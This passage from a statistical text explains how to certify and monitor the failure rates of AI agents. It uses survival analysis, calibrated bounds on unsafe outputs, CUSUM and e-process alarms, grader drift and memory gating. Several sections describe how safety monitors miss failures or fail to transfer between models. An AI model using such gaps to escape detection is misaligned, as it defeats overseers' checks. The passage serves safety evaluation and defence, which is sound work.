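Suppose the shop tests its agent on a simulated customer who never stops asking for a late refund, so a run can end only in a wrongful refund or at the step limit. Four runs have a limit of 10 steps. One of them fails at step 4, and the other three reach the limit. Six runs have a limit of 20 steps. Three of them fail, at steps 8, 15 and 18, and the other three reach the limit.

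Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published the standard method for such data in 1958. It estimates the hazard at each step as the number of failures divided by the number of runs still going, then multiplies the survival probabilities of the individual steps.

| Step | Runs still going | Failures | Estimated hazard | Estimated survival past this step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 1 | 10% | 90% |
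| 8 | 9 | 1 | 11% | 80% |
| 15 | 5 | 1 | 20% | 64% |
| 18 | 4 | 1 | 25% | 48% |

The first two rows include the three runs cut off at step 10, and later rows exclude them. The estimated probability of a failure within 20 steps is 52 per cent.

If the shop counted all the unfinished runs as safe, it would estimate the risk at 40 per cent. This is an underestimate because three of those runs stopped at step 10, before they could fail in steps 11 to 20. Dropping all the unfinished runs would leave only failures and give an estimate of 100 per cent. Dropping just the three runs that stopped at step 10 would leave four failures in seven runs, or 57 per cent. This estimate is also biased upwards, because the count still includes the run that failed at step 4, which had the same 10-step limit.

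*Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (2026), which applies the method to language-model agents, calculates 95 per cent intervals with Greenwood's formula. The standard error is

S(t)·√( Σ d/(r(r − d)) ),

where d is the number of failures at a step, r is the number of runs still going, and the sum covers every step up to t. For the ten runs, the interval for survival past step 20 goes from 11 to 85 per cent. The formula is a large-sample approximation, so even this wide interval is only rough. If all the runs had the same limit, the shop could use the exact Clopper–Pearson interval for the share that failed.

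The Kaplan–Meier method assumes that the runs cut off at a given step have the same future risk as those that continue. Here the assumption holds if the shop assigned the limits at random before the runs began.

### Runs that end in other ways

Real customers often accept a refusal, and the agent can then no longer fail in that run. If we treated such runs as censored, we would estimate how often the agent would fail if no customer ever gave up, rather than how often it actually fails.

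The difference can be large. In the example of the arguing customer from the section on Markov chains, each step had a 1 per cent chance of a wrongful refund and a 9 per cent chance of a correct refusal. If the shop treats refusals as censoring, the Kaplan–Meier estimate of failure within 20 steps is about 18 per cent, and it approaches 100 per cent as the step limit rises. The agent actually fails within 20 steps in about 9 per cent of runs, and eventually in 10 per cent.

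*A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) recommends the Aalen–Johansen estimator for agents whose runs can end in several ways. The estimator multiplies the hazard of failure at each step by the probability that the run is still going, then adds up the results. It needs no assumption about the shape of the hazards, but it needs the time and type of ending for every run, which evaluations seldom record.

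### A hazard that changes within the observed steps

The Kaplan–Meier method estimates each step's hazard separately, so the hazard can rise or fall in any pattern. Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, observed a large change in the hazard in 84,540 runs of a simple waiting game. At each of 20 steps, the agent could take a small reward, which counted as a failure, or wait for a larger one at the end.

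In 6.2 per cent of runs, the agent failed at the first step. By step 20, 17.6 per cent had failed, so the hazard averaged about 0.7 per cent over the remaining 19 steps. If it had stayed at 6.2 per cent, only 28 per cent of runs would have lasted to the end, instead of 82.4 per cent. The estimate of 82.4 per cent is valid however the hazard changed between steps.

These figures combine eight models and many sets of instructions. The hazard was low throughout for GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, peaked early for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and had a second peak late in the run for Llama 3.1 8B. The odds of failing at a given step were about 8.7 times as high for agents told to play a child as for agents told to play an adult. The combined hazard can therefore fall simply because the runs most likely to fail end early and the safer ones remain.

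### Beyond the last observed step

If every run stops at step 20, the data contain no information about the hazard at step 21. To estimate survival over a longer run, the shop has to assume a shape for the hazard.

The simplest assumption is a constant hazard. If 95 per cent of runs survive 10 steps, then 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent, survive 100. A common alternative is the Weibull curve,

S(t) = exp( −(t/s)ᵏ ),

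where s sets the time scale. The hazard falls over time if k is below 1, stays constant if k = 1, and rises if k is above 1. The curves in this table all give 95 per cent survival over 10 steps.

| k | Hazard | Survival over 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Falls | 82% |
| 1 | Constant | 60% |
| 1.5 | Rises | 20% |

Sampling error adds to this uncertainty. If the 95 per cent survival estimate comes from 10 failures in 200 runs, the exact 95 per cent confidence interval for survival over 10 steps is 91.0 to 97.6 per cent. Even if the hazard is constant, the corresponding interval for survival over 100 steps is 39 to 78 per cent. More runs of 10 steps would narrow this interval, but only longer runs can test the assumed shape of the hazard beyond 10 steps.

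### Constant hazard and the length of tasks

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that AI agents have a roughly constant hazard. He used data from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), in which the research organisation METR measured the length of a task by how long a human takes to complete it. An agent's 50 per cent horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

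If the hazard per human minute is constant, doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success. The 50 per cent horizon is then a half-life, and the 80 per cent horizon should be 0.32 times as long. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the 50 per cent horizon was 59 minutes, which predicts an 80 per cent horizon of 19 minutes, compared with METR's estimate of 15. Ord suggested, as an explanation for the constant hazard, that long tasks consist of many subtasks and that failing any one of them fails the whole task. He presented the constant hazard as an approximation that might not hold for other tasks.

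METR's data had already suggested that the hazard is not constant. Across models, the 80 per cent horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50 per cent horizon, whereas a constant hazard predicts a factor of about three. In January, Hamilton (2026) fitted Weibull curves to the data and found k below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for humans. In February, Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* accepted that the hazard probably falls during a task. It also noted that METR's log-logistic curve fits slightly better than the Weibull curve but gives a 99 per cent horizon 20 times as long. The data therefore provide little evidence about the very high success rates that a safety claim needs.

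Reading these curves as hazards is also problematic because each point compares different tasks, and some tasks are harder per minute than others. Suppose half of all tasks have a constant hazard of 1 per cent per minute and the other half 10 per cent. On average, the agent fails in 37 per cent of runs within the first ten minutes, and in 25 per cent of the surviving runs within the next ten. The hazard appears to fall, although it is constant in every task. Ord warned of this effect in a 2025 footnote.

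Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that, in a model where tasks differ in difficulty but share one hazard shape, a fitted k of 0.6 is compatible with any true k of 0.6 or more, including a constant or rising hazard.

Repeated runs of the same tasks can help show whether the hazard rises or falls. In Zhao's model, the chance that two runs of a task both succeed equals the chance that one run succeeds on a task 2^(1/k) times as long. This factor is 2 under a constant hazard and larger under a falling one, such as 3.2 when k is 0.6. None of Zhao's main analyses of METR's repeated runs showed a factor reliably above 2, so they gave no evidence of a falling hazard. For nine of the ten leading models in the newer data, the factor was reliably below 2, which suggests a rising hazard. But when Zhao used only tasks that humans had been timed on, the factor was not reliably below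 2 for any of the ten.

Even this method assumes that the first part of a long task is as hard as the same work on its own. Zhao tested this assumption on 100 chains of simple arithmetic, running each chain eight times at each of two lengths. Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task had 24 steps, but in 573 of 800 when it had 48. The drop was larger for gpt-oss-20b, which was tested on chains of 48 and 96 steps. Much of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt.

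The hazard also rose within the longer runs. In the same experiment, the share of 48-step runs with every step right was about 50 percentage points lower than predicted from the first 24 steps under a constant hazard. Agents with tools may behave differently from models doing arithmetic, but the result shows that extrapolating from short runs can be badly wrong. Zhao recommends recording at fixed checkpoints whether each run is still correct, so that analysts can compare the same early steps in tasks of different lengths.

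### A calibrated lower bound on the time to failure

An analyst can avoid extrapolation by predicting only a lower limit on T, within the range that the test could observe. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2025) does this for language models that answer the same prompt repeatedly. Here T is the number of responses up to and including the first one that an automatic check labels unsafe. A harmless-looking request for a joke might first produce an offensive one on the hundredth attempt.

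The prompts must be i.i.d., but the responses to one prompt can depend on each other in any way. For example, an attacker may rewrite the request after every refusal. The aim is to compute a lower bound L(x) for each new prompt x such that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the data used to construct it,

Pr( T ≥ L(X) ) ≥ 1 − α.

Davidov and colleagues first train a model to predict quantiles of T. The quantile q_τ(x) is the number of responses to prompt x within which an unsafe one appears with probability τ. If each response is independently unsafe with probability 0.001, the quantile for τ = 0.1 is 106. Because the predictions may be wrong, they are checked on separate calibration prompts. For each τ, Davidov and colleagues estimate the share of prompts that produce an unsafe response before the predicted q_τ(x). They then choose the largest τ for which this share is at most α at that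 τ and at every smaller one. The predicted quantile at the chosen τ is the lower bound on T.

Checking whether an unsafe response comes before the 1,000th can take 999 responses, so Davidov and colleagues set a total sampling budget. For each calibration prompt, they calculate the largest number of responses they might need, up to a cap M. With a known probability π, they generate up to that number, and otherwise they generate none. They give each selected prompt a weight of 1/π to make up for the skipped prompts, which makes the weighted estimate right on average. For example, a prompt with a one in two chance of selection counts twice.

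Large weights make the estimate noisy, so the method uses the selection probabilities that minimise the average weight within the budget. A prompt that needs four times as many responses as another is half as likely to be selected, unless the budget allows a probability of 1.

If γ is the largest possible weight and n the number of calibration prompts, the coverage theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

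Pr( T ≥ L(X) ) ≥ 1 − α − √( (2γ² + 5)·ln(1/δ)/n ).

The target error rate α is the share of future prompts that may produce an unsafe response earlier than predicted. δ is the chance that unrepresentative calibration data make the true share exceed α by more than the square-root term. The theorem holds for any language model, even if the predicted quantiles are poor, but poor predictions can make the bounds too low to be useful.

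### The Llama 3.2 experiment

Davidov and colleagues tested the method on 99,442 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset of half-finished sentences for measuring toxic language. Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, completed the sentences, and a classifier labelled each completion as toxic or not. The experiment used about 30 million completions, most of them to train the predictor, with 500 for each training prompt.

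The target coverage was 90 per cent, with a fifth of the prompts used for calibration and γ = 2. At δ = 0.05, the square-root term is 4.4 percentage points, so the theorem guarantees coverage of at least 85.6 per cent. Reducing δ to one in a million would lower the guarantee to 80.5 per cent. Across five repetitions, measured coverage stayed close to 90 per cent at every budget, from an average of 10 to 1,200 responses per calibration prompt. The uncalibrated predictor's bounds were too cautious. A simpler scheme, which drew each prompt's sampling limit at random without regard to the prompt, gave invalid and unstable bounds at small budgets.

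With γ = 2, the cap M was twice the average budget per prompt, so no bound could exceed 20 responses at the smallest budget or 2,400 at the largest, however safe the prompt was. Larger budgets gave higher and more useful bounds.

The 90 per cent is an average over all prompts, so the bounds could be wrong for every prompt in a group that makes up a tenth of them. Davidov and colleagues warn against selecting prompts with especially high bounds and assuming that 90 per cent still applies to them. They also treated the classifier's labels as correct.

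### Why the budget may not react to the responses

The theorem requires the sampling limit for a prompt to be independent of T, given the prompt. The tester can base the limit on the prompt, because the limit is then set before any response exists. The tester can also stop at the first unsafe response, because T is then known.

The assumption fails if the tester changes the limit in response to safe but worrying responses. Suppose a model's responses to some prompts grow ruder before one becomes toxic. If the tester stopped sampling whenever the responses became rude, the toxic ones would never appear in the data. The estimated share of early failures would then be too low, and the lower bounds too high. The weights cannot correct this because they account only for the random draw made before sampling.

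### From prompts to agent runs

For the refund agent, whole runs replace prompts and steps replace responses. The shop could then use a customer's opening request to predict how many steps the agent can take before a wrongful refund becomes likely. Steps within a run may depend on each other, but the runs must be i.i.d. If a run ends in a correct refusal, the shop can treat T as infinite, since no failure can follow.

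Cost is a larger obstacle, because an agent run costs far more than generating a sentence with a small model. With 500 calibration runs, γ = 2 and δ = 0.05, the square-root term is 28 percentage points, so a target of 90 per cent guarantees only 62 per cent. Reducing the term to 5 points takes about 15,600 runs. If the shop only needs the failure rate within one fixed step limit, Hoeffding's one-sided bound gives a margin of 5.5 points from 500 runs.

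With agents, the censoring assumption is also easy to break, because a monitor or an employee may stop a run that looks dangerous. Suppose that in 20 of 100 test runs the agent starts to negotiate at step 5 and would pay a wrongful refund at step 8, while the other 80 runs would never fail. If a monitor stops those 20 runs at step 6 and the shop records them as censored, the Kaplan–Meier estimate of survival is 100 per cent, whereas it would be 80 per cent without the monitor. The test shows that the agent paid no wrongful refunds with the monitor running, but it does not measure how safe the agent is without it.

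A limit on cost or tokens can cause the same bias. If an agent tends to write longer messages when it has misread the policy, those runs reach a token limit after fewer steps, so the runs most likely to fail are underrepresented at later steps.

In a test with payments blocked, the shop could let a random fifth of the flagged runs continue and count each continued run five times. On average, four of the 20 dangerous runs would continue and fail, which gives the correct estimate of 20 failures in 100. Davidov and colleagues use the same weighting idea, but their theorem does not cover this case because the decision to stop depends on what happened during the run.

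## Detecting a change in behaviour and certifying again

No test of past runs can rule out that the agent will behave differently tomorrow. The shop can treat its bound as a certificate, to be withdrawn and tested again when the evidence shows a change. Xie describes the moment of withdrawal as an alarm time, the first time a statistic computed from the results so far passes a threshold. The value of the certificate depends on how often the alarm is false and how long it takes to detect a real change.

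### A cumulative sum and a bet

Suppose the agent failed in 2 per cent of runs when the shop certified it, and the shop wants to notice a rise to 6 per cent. A failure is three times as likely at the new rate as at the old one, and a success is 0.94/0.98, or about 0.96, times as likely. The cumulative-sum detector (CUSUM), which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up the logarithms of these ratios and never lets the sum fall below zero:

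Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + 1.10) after a failure, and Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ − 0.042) after a success.

An e-process can use the same ratios without the reset. The shop bets a dollar, as before, but now against the claim that every run has at most a 2 per cent chance of failing, given the past. Each failure triples its money and each success multiplies it by 0.96. The alarm sounds when the money reaches $20, which limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 per cent. The table shows both detectors on the same runs.

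| Runs | Result | Cumulative sum | Value of the bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | 40 successes | 0 | $0.19 |
| 41 | Failure | 1.10 | $0.57 |
| 42–51 | 10 successes | 0.68 | $0.37 |
| 52 | Failure | 1.78 | $1.12 |
| 53–60 | 8 successes | 1.45 | $0.80 |
| 61 | Failure | 2.55 | $2.41 |
| 62–73 | 12 successes | 2.05 | $1.46 |
| 74 | Failure | 3.14 | $4.38 |

With a threshold of 3.0, the logarithm of 20, the cumulative sum raises an alarm at run 74. The bet is still far from $20 at that point because it lost four fifths of its starting dollar over the first 40 successes. After 1,000 runs at the old rate, the bet has lost almost all its value, and it then takes about 820 runs to detect a rise to 6 per cent.

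The cumulative sum avoids this problem by discarding past successes, but it will eventually raise a false alarm. If the shop bets a new dollar before every run, the cumulative sum is the logarithm of the value of the most successful bet, or zero if all the bets have lost money. While the failure rate is unchanged, the total value of the bets equals, on average, the number of dollars placed. If the alarm is raised when the best bet reaches $20, the total is then at least $20, so the average number of runs before a false alarm is at least 20. In general, a threshold of h on the cumulative sum guarantees an average of at least eʰ runs.

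This guarantee is very loose here. At a threshold of 3.0, there are actually about 1,400 runs between false alarms on average, or roughly one false alarm a month at 300 requests a week. Raising the threshold to 5.3 reduces this to about one a year, and a rise to 6 per cent then takes about 180 runs on average to detect.

To limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, the shop can divide one dollar among bets that start at different times. For example, it could open a new bet every 300 runs and give the j-th bet 1/(j(j + 1)) of the dollar. These shares add up to the whole dollar, so the limit of 5 per cent still holds. A rise after 1,000 runs then takes about 295 runs to detect instead of 820.

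### How long detection takes

After a rise to 6 per cent, the logarithm of a bet grows per run by an average of

0.06·ln(0.06/0.02) + 0.94·ln(0.94/0.98) = 0.0267.

This number is the relative entropy between the new failure rate and the old one, a measure of how quickly data from the first reveal that they do not come from the second. An alarm requires growth of ln(1/α), where α is the permitted chance of a false alarm, so

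delay ≈ ln(1/α) / relative entropy.

At α = 0.05, this is 3.00/0.0267, or about 112 runs. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* gives the same formula for the expected length of Wald's sequential test. The formula assumes that the bet starts when the change happens and has the right size for the new rate.

| New failure rate (old rate 2%) | Approximate delay | Extra failures during the delay |
|---|---|---|
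| 3% | 1,352 runs | 14 |
| 4% | 378 runs | 8 |
| 6% | 112 runs | 4 |
| 10% | 36 runs | 3 |
| 20% | 10 runs | 2 |

Small rises in the failure rate cause the most extra failures because they take so long to detect. They take even longer if the shop designed its bet for a larger rise. A bet designed for a failure rate of 6 per cent needs about 760 runs to detect a rise to 4 per cent. If the new rate is below about 3.7 per cent, the bet loses money on average and may never raise an alarm.

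The shop also does not know the old rate exactly, but it can bet against the rate's certified upper limit, which was 2.8 per cent for 60 failures in 3,000 runs. An alarm then means that some run had a failure probability above that limit. Detecting a change this way takes longer, about 210 runs for a rise to 6 per cent.

During the delay, the certificate is false but still in force. At 300 requests a week, 112 runs take less than three days, and the agent makes about seven wrongful refunds in that time instead of two. This assumes the shop checks every run immediately. If employees check only one run in ten, the same alarm takes nearly four weeks, during which the agent makes about 67 wrongful refunds. If a single failure could do serious damage, the shop needs protection that does not depend on an alarm, such as a cap on the amount the agent can refund.

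The agent's behaviour can change without raising an alarm, because the 5 per cent limit applies only to false alarms. After the failure rate rises to 6 per cent, the agent still has a 29 per cent chance of completing the next 20 runs without a failure. To show that the failure rate is still low, the shop needs an upper limit on it calculated from recent runs.

### Whether the agent or the grader changed

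If a language model grades the runs, an alarm could mean that the agent has got worse or that the grader has become stricter. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) separates the two with anchors, a fixed set of old items that people have already scored. After every few new items, the current grader rescores a randomly chosen anchor, and an e-process tracks the gap between its scores and the human ones. A change in the agent cannot affect this gap, because the anchors stay the same. The refund shop could use as anchors 200 old traces that its employees have already scored.

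Other e-processes monitor the grader's scores on new items for a drop. If the anchor alarm sounds before the main alarm, or within a set number of items after it (the guard window), the verdict is that the grader changed. If only the main alarm sounds, the verdict is that the system changed.

Li tested this on 1,498 assistant responses and 1,498 summaries, all with human ratings. For each condition, Li simulated 60 streams of 1,200 items, with any change coming after the first 300. Li also tested a rolling-window z-test, repeated after every observation at the 5 per cent level, which Li calls the industry default. In streams without drift, the z-test raised a false alarm in 75 per cent of those made up of responses and 67 per cent of those made up of summaries. The anchor e-process did so in 3 per cent of both, within its limit of 10 per cent.

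One change replaced the grader, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with the slightly more lenient Gemini 3.5 Flash. With 200 anchors and a check after every fifth item, the e-process detected the change in all 60 streams of responses and in 50 of 60 streams of summaries. A calibrated version of the Page–Hinkley test, a relative of CUSUM, detected it in only 8 per cent of response streams and 40 per cent of summary streams. The e-process still took a median of about 500 items or more to detect the change. With 50 anchors and a check after every twentieth item, the e-process detected it in only 4 of 60 streams on each dataset.

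The method never attributed the effect of the more lenient grader to the system, but this was partly inevitable because the main monitor reacts only to falling scores. A stricter scoring prompt was a harder test because it lowers scores, as a worse system would. With a guard window of 50 items, the method wrongly attributed the drop to the system in 29 of 120 streams of responses. A window of 300 reduced this to 10, and to none for the summaries, where the stricter prompt had lowered scores more.

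In half of these 120 streams, the product had also got worse, but Li still counts "grader changed" as the correct verdict because a changed grader invalidates the main alarm. A team therefore has to check the product again after dealing with the grader. When only the product got worse, the method reported no change in 17 of 60 streams of responses and 2 of 60 streams of summaries.

Li's limit on false alarms requires the exact average score that an unchanged grader gives the anchors. Li calculates it from stored scores, which works only if the grader always gives the same item the same score. If the scores varied from call to call, one would need to score the anchors repeatedly at the start and allow for some error.

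Steady anchor scores also do not prove that a fall in the agent's scores reflects worse behaviour. Fiedler's comparison of two models showed that a grader can make very different errors on different agents. If a model update changes the refund agent's writing style, an unchanged grader could start flagging sound runs while its scores on the old traces stay the same.

### A few human labels among many automatic ones

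This last problem disappears if people keep labelling some of the current runs. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine a few human labels with many automatic ones. In each period, they estimate the failure rate as

η × (flagged share of unlabelled runs) + (failed share of labelled runs) − η × (flagged share of labelled runs).

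Suppose η = 1 and the grader flags 6.7 per cent of the unlabelled runs and 7 per cent of the labelled ones, while people find failures in 2 per cent of the labelled ones. The estimated failure rate is then 6.7 + 2 − 7 = 1.7 per cent. This estimate is right on average however bad the grader is, and even if the grader changes, as long as the shop picks the labelled runs at random and sets η from earlier data.

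A bad grader can still make the estimate noisier. The refund shop's grader catches 90 per cent of failures and wrongly flags 5 per cent of sound runs. With one labelled run for every 15 unlabelled ones and η = 1, the estimate's variance would be 2.7 times what it would be using the human labels alone. The best value of η is about 0.25, which makes the variance about a fifth lower than with human labels alone. Zhang and colleagues estimate η from recent data for this reason.

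Their monitor raises an alarm when a lower confidence limit on the running average failure rate exceeds an upper limit on the original rate plus a tolerance. They prove that the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most the sum of the two limits' error allowances. The distribution may change in any way over time, but the data points must be independent.

In a test on a small language model that answered exam and common-sense questions, the false-alarm rate stayed below its target of 15 per cent. That target is generous, and a stricter one would mean longer delays. The questions became harder at step 200, and the average error rate passed the tolerated level at step 280. The monitor raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with 530 when it used human labels alone. With GPT-4.1 as the grader and an adaptive η, the alarm came at about step 450. Each step used one human label, so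 even with the best grader, the alarm came about 170 labels after the error rate passed the tolerated level.

The monitor, like the martingale bounds, tracks an average over all past runs, so a long good record delays the alarm. With a tolerance of two percentage points, a rise from 2 to 6 per cent after 3,000 runs would not justify an alarm for another 3,000 runs.

### Drift scores and recoverable compliance

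Some monitors report a single drift score instead of estimating a failure rate. Bhardwaj's Agent Behavioral Contracts framework, from February 2026, defines one that *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* restates:

D = 0.6 × (weighted share of rules broken) + 0.4 × (distance between recent and reference actions).

The weights are defaults. The distance is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between how often the agent has recently taken each kind of action and how often it did so in a session that followed the rules. It is 0 if the two distributions are equal and 1 if they have no kind of action in common.

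The drift score does not measure the probability of failure. Suppose half of the refund agent's actions are order lookups and half are messages, and the shop replaces its lookup tool with a new one that works equally well. The distance becomes 0.5 and the drift score 0.2, although the agent breaks no rule. If the agent instead starts to pay late refunds, with the same mix of actions as before, it might break one rule out of ten, which gives a score of only 0.06. An alarm threshold of 0.1 would therefore flag the new tool but not the late refunds.

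The framework also models how the score moves over time, and its design criterion is an expected drift below 1. An agent meets this criterion if its rate of recovery exceeds its natural rate of drift. But the score cannot exceed 1 by definition, so meeting the criterion is little evidence that the agent is safe.

The framework's notion of (p, δ, k)-satisfaction is closer to a failure probability. It divides rules into hard ones, which the agent may never break, and soft ones, which it may break if it recovers. (Here δ is a tolerance and not a confidence level.) An agent satisfies its contract if both of these statements hold for a session of a given length:

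- With probability at least p, the agent follows every hard rule at every step.
- With probability at least p, whenever the share of soft rules it follows drops below 1 − δ, the share returns to at least 1 − δ within k steps.

For the refund agent, the 30-day limit could be a hard rule and a polite tone a soft one. The shop can certify either statement with the usual bounds by treating each session as one trial. Fifty-nine independent sessions without a hard violation would support p = 0.95 for the first statement at 95 per cent confidence. With p = 0.95 for each statement, both might hold together in only 90 per cent of sessions. The recovery condition is also lenient, because with k = 3 an agent can meet it while breaking the soft rules in three of every four steps.

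### Monitors that do not transfer

A monitor that learns normal behaviour has to learn it again when the model changes. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) trained monitors on healthy runs only. The monitors predict each step's features, such as the text, the tool calls and the model's uncertainty, and add up unexpectedly large errors with a CUSUM. Dubey set the alarm threshold from the highest scores in other healthy runs, with a target false-alarm rate of 5 per cent.

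Dubey calibrated a monitor on an agent based on Qwen2.5 7B, then used it on an agent based on Llama 3.1 8B with the same tasks and tools. The monitor raised an alarm in 75 per cent of the Llama agent's healthy runs. It scored a failed run higher than a healthy one in about 53 per cent of pairs, hardly better than guessing. After recalibration on the Llama agent's runs, it did so in 88.5 per cent of pairs.

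A monitor that still ranks runs fairly well can have a useless threshold. On runs from another project, one of Dubey's monitors ranked a failed run above a healthy one in 74.5 per cent of pairs, but with its threshold set to allow 5 per cent false alarms, it caught only 4.8 per cent of failures.

Fixed checks can transfer better. Dubey also wrote a program that recalculates a run's reported total from the tool results the agent received. It needs no training, and in a test on the Llama agent it caught all 110 failures and raised no false alarms in 10 healthy runs. Such a check works only if the right answer can be worked out from the trace. The refund shop could check the delivery date this way, but not whether a customer meant to confirm the amount.

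### Which old runs still count

Xie notes that the old guarantees may have to be suspended and rebuilt after an alarm. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* ties every certificate to a specific mix of tasks, set of model versions and arrangement of agents, and the certificate does not transfer if any of these changes. Some of the old runs may still be usable, however.

Suppose the shop repairs the payment tool without changing its name or the description that the model reads. The new agent behaves exactly like the old one until it first calls that tool. If 600 of 3,000 test runs called it, the other 2,400 are still valid runs of the new agent. In each of the 600, the shop can restore the state just before the first call and continue from there with the repaired tool. It then has 3,000 runs of the new agent after partly rerunning only 600. This requires a test environment that the shop can restore,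 including the simulated customer. The shop also must not have chosen the repair based on its results on these same runs, because that would bring back the selection problem.

| What changed | Old runs the shop can keep | What it needs to add |
|---|---|---|
| Model, system prompt or sampling settings | None, except as a baseline for comparison | Fresh runs of the new version |
| The inside of one tool | Runs that never called it | New continuations of the others from the first call |
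| One note in memory | Runs in which the agent would never have retrieved the note | New continuations of the others from the first retrieval |
| The mix of known kinds of request | All, with new weights | More runs of kinds that have become common |
| The grader | All traces | New verdicts and new estimates of the grader's errors |
| Something unknown, after an alarm | None | Runs from after the alarm |

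In the last case, the shop cannot simply keep the runs from before the cumulative sum started to rise, because the change may have begun earlier. The runs that set off the alarm are also a poor sample, because they were selected for having many failures.

### A new error allowance each time

Every certificate has some chance of being false when the shop issues it. If the shop certifies 14 versions independently at 95 per cent confidence, the chance that at least one certificate is false can be as high as 51 per cent. To keep the total below 5 per cent, the shop can give the j-th attempt an error allowance of 0.05/(j(j + 1)), which is 2.5 per cent for the first attempt, 0.83 per cent for the second and 0.42 per cent for the third. By the union bound, the chance that any certificate is false when issued is then at most 5 per cent, however many certificates there are and whatever prompted each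 new version.

Later certificates need more runs, but the number grows slowly. To certify a failure rate below 1 per cent, the first attempt needs 368 runs without a failure, the tenth 766 and the fiftieth 1,079, whereas a single certificate at 95 per cent confidence needs 299. Failed attempts use up part of the error allowance too. A team that tests successive versions until one passes, and counts only the last test against its allowance, makes the same mistake as the developer who reports only the best prompt. The alarm between certificates also needs its own allowance for false alarms.

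### Updating memory behind a gate

An agent that learns from its work may change its memory many times a day, and a full certification for every note would be impractical. In *When Should Agents Remember?*, Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026) test each proposed note before the agent may keep it. Each note contains the condition under which it applies, the action to take, the expected effect and a way for a program to check the result. For example, the refund agent might propose a note to look up the delivery date before discussing an amount.

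The system applies the note temporarily and compares the agent with and without it on three sets of test tasks (probes). The first set contains tasks the note should help with, the second contains tasks chosen to expose where it does harm, and the third contains tasks the agent could already solve. The agent keeps the note if the average gain on the first set is at least 3 percentage points, the failure rate on the second is at most 5 per cent, and the average loss on the third is at most 1 point. If a useful note fails only in cases that a narrower condition could exclude, the system rewrites the condition once and tests again.

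Tang and colleagues prove a guarantee for a stricter gate, which applies these limits to confidence bounds instead of observed averages. With probability at least 1 − α, every note that passes in a given round meets all three limits on the populations from which the probes are drawn. The proof uses a union bound over the candidate notes and the three measurements, and it requires fresh random probes that were not used to write or revise the notes.

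The experiments used the simpler gate, with 8 probes in the first set and 16 in each of the others. A note could pass the 5 per cent limit only if it caused no failures in 16 tasks. A note that causes failures in 10 per cent of tasks would still pass that limit with probability 19 per cent. With three candidate notes and α = 0.05 divided equally among the three measurements, the stricter gate would need at least 206 clean probes in the second set and about 1,400 in the third. With only 8 probes in the first set, no note could pass the stricter gate, because the margin of error is larger than the largest possible gain. The system also picks the harmful-case probes for their estimated risk, whereas the theorem assumes random draws.

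The simpler gate still seems useful in practice. Tang and colleagues report that 3.6 per cent of the accepted notes were harmful, compared with 10.6 per cent without the probes for harmful cases. These rates come from their benchmarks, and the theorem does not guarantee them.

Even the stricter gate has limits for the refund shop. If the requests in deployment differ from the probe population by a total variation distance of ρ, the failure rate on harmful cases can exceed the certified rate by up to ρ. The guarantee also covers only one round at a time, so an agent that updates its memory every day needs a shrinking allowance like the one for repeated certificates. Permitted losses can also add up. Fifty notes that each lower the success rate on old tasks by one percentage point would all pass, but together they could lower it by up to 50 points. The shop therefore still has to freeze the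 agent from time to time and certify it as a whole on fresh runs.

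## Combining bounds across components that fail together

The certificates so far cover one agent at a time, but a shop may use several. One agent might talk to the customer, a second check the order against the refund policy, and a third issue the payment. Testing the whole system is expensive, so the shop might test each agent separately and calculate the system's reliability from the results. The usual calculation multiplies the agents' success probabilities, which is correct only if the agents fail independently.

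### Why the direction of the error depends on the design

Suppose two agents each succeed on 90 per cent of requests. If they fail independently, both succeed on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 per cent of requests, and at least one succeeds on 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 99 per cent. If they always fail on the same requests, perhaps because both use the same model and it misreads a clause of the policy, both figures are 90 per cent.

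| Design | Reliability if failures are independent | Reliability if failures are perfectly shared |
|---|---|---|
| The system needs both agents | 81% | 90% |
| The system needs either agent | 99% | 90% |

Suppose two agents handling a shop's refunds each fail on 10 per cent of requests, and always on the same ones. If one agent finds the order and the other works out the amount, both must be right, and multiplying their success rates underestimates how often that happens. If the second agent instead reviews the first one's decisions, a wrongful refund goes out only when both are wrong. Multiplying their failure rates then gives 1 per cent, when the true rate is 10 per cent.

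For two agents with failure probabilities f₁ and f₂ and a correlation of ρ between their failures,

Pr(both fail) = f₁f₂ + ρ·√( f₁(1 − f₁)·f₂(1 − f₂) ).

When two agents' failures are positively correlated, the probability that both fail exceeds the product of their individual failure probabilities, and the probability that both succeed exceeds the product of their individual success probabilities by the same amount. If each agent succeeds 90 per cent of the time, a correlation of 0.5 raises the chance that both fail from 1 to 5.5 per cent.

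Two papers from 2026 reach seemingly contradictory conclusions about assuming independence because they consider different designs. Bensalem and colleagues, writing in May, call a system safe only if every safety layer keeps its guarantee. They wrote that if several layers share a language model, assuming independence makes the bounds pessimistic, so the bounds are valid but perhaps too strict to certify a safe system. In August, *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* concluded that the same assumption gives too much credit to redundant agents, which back each other up.

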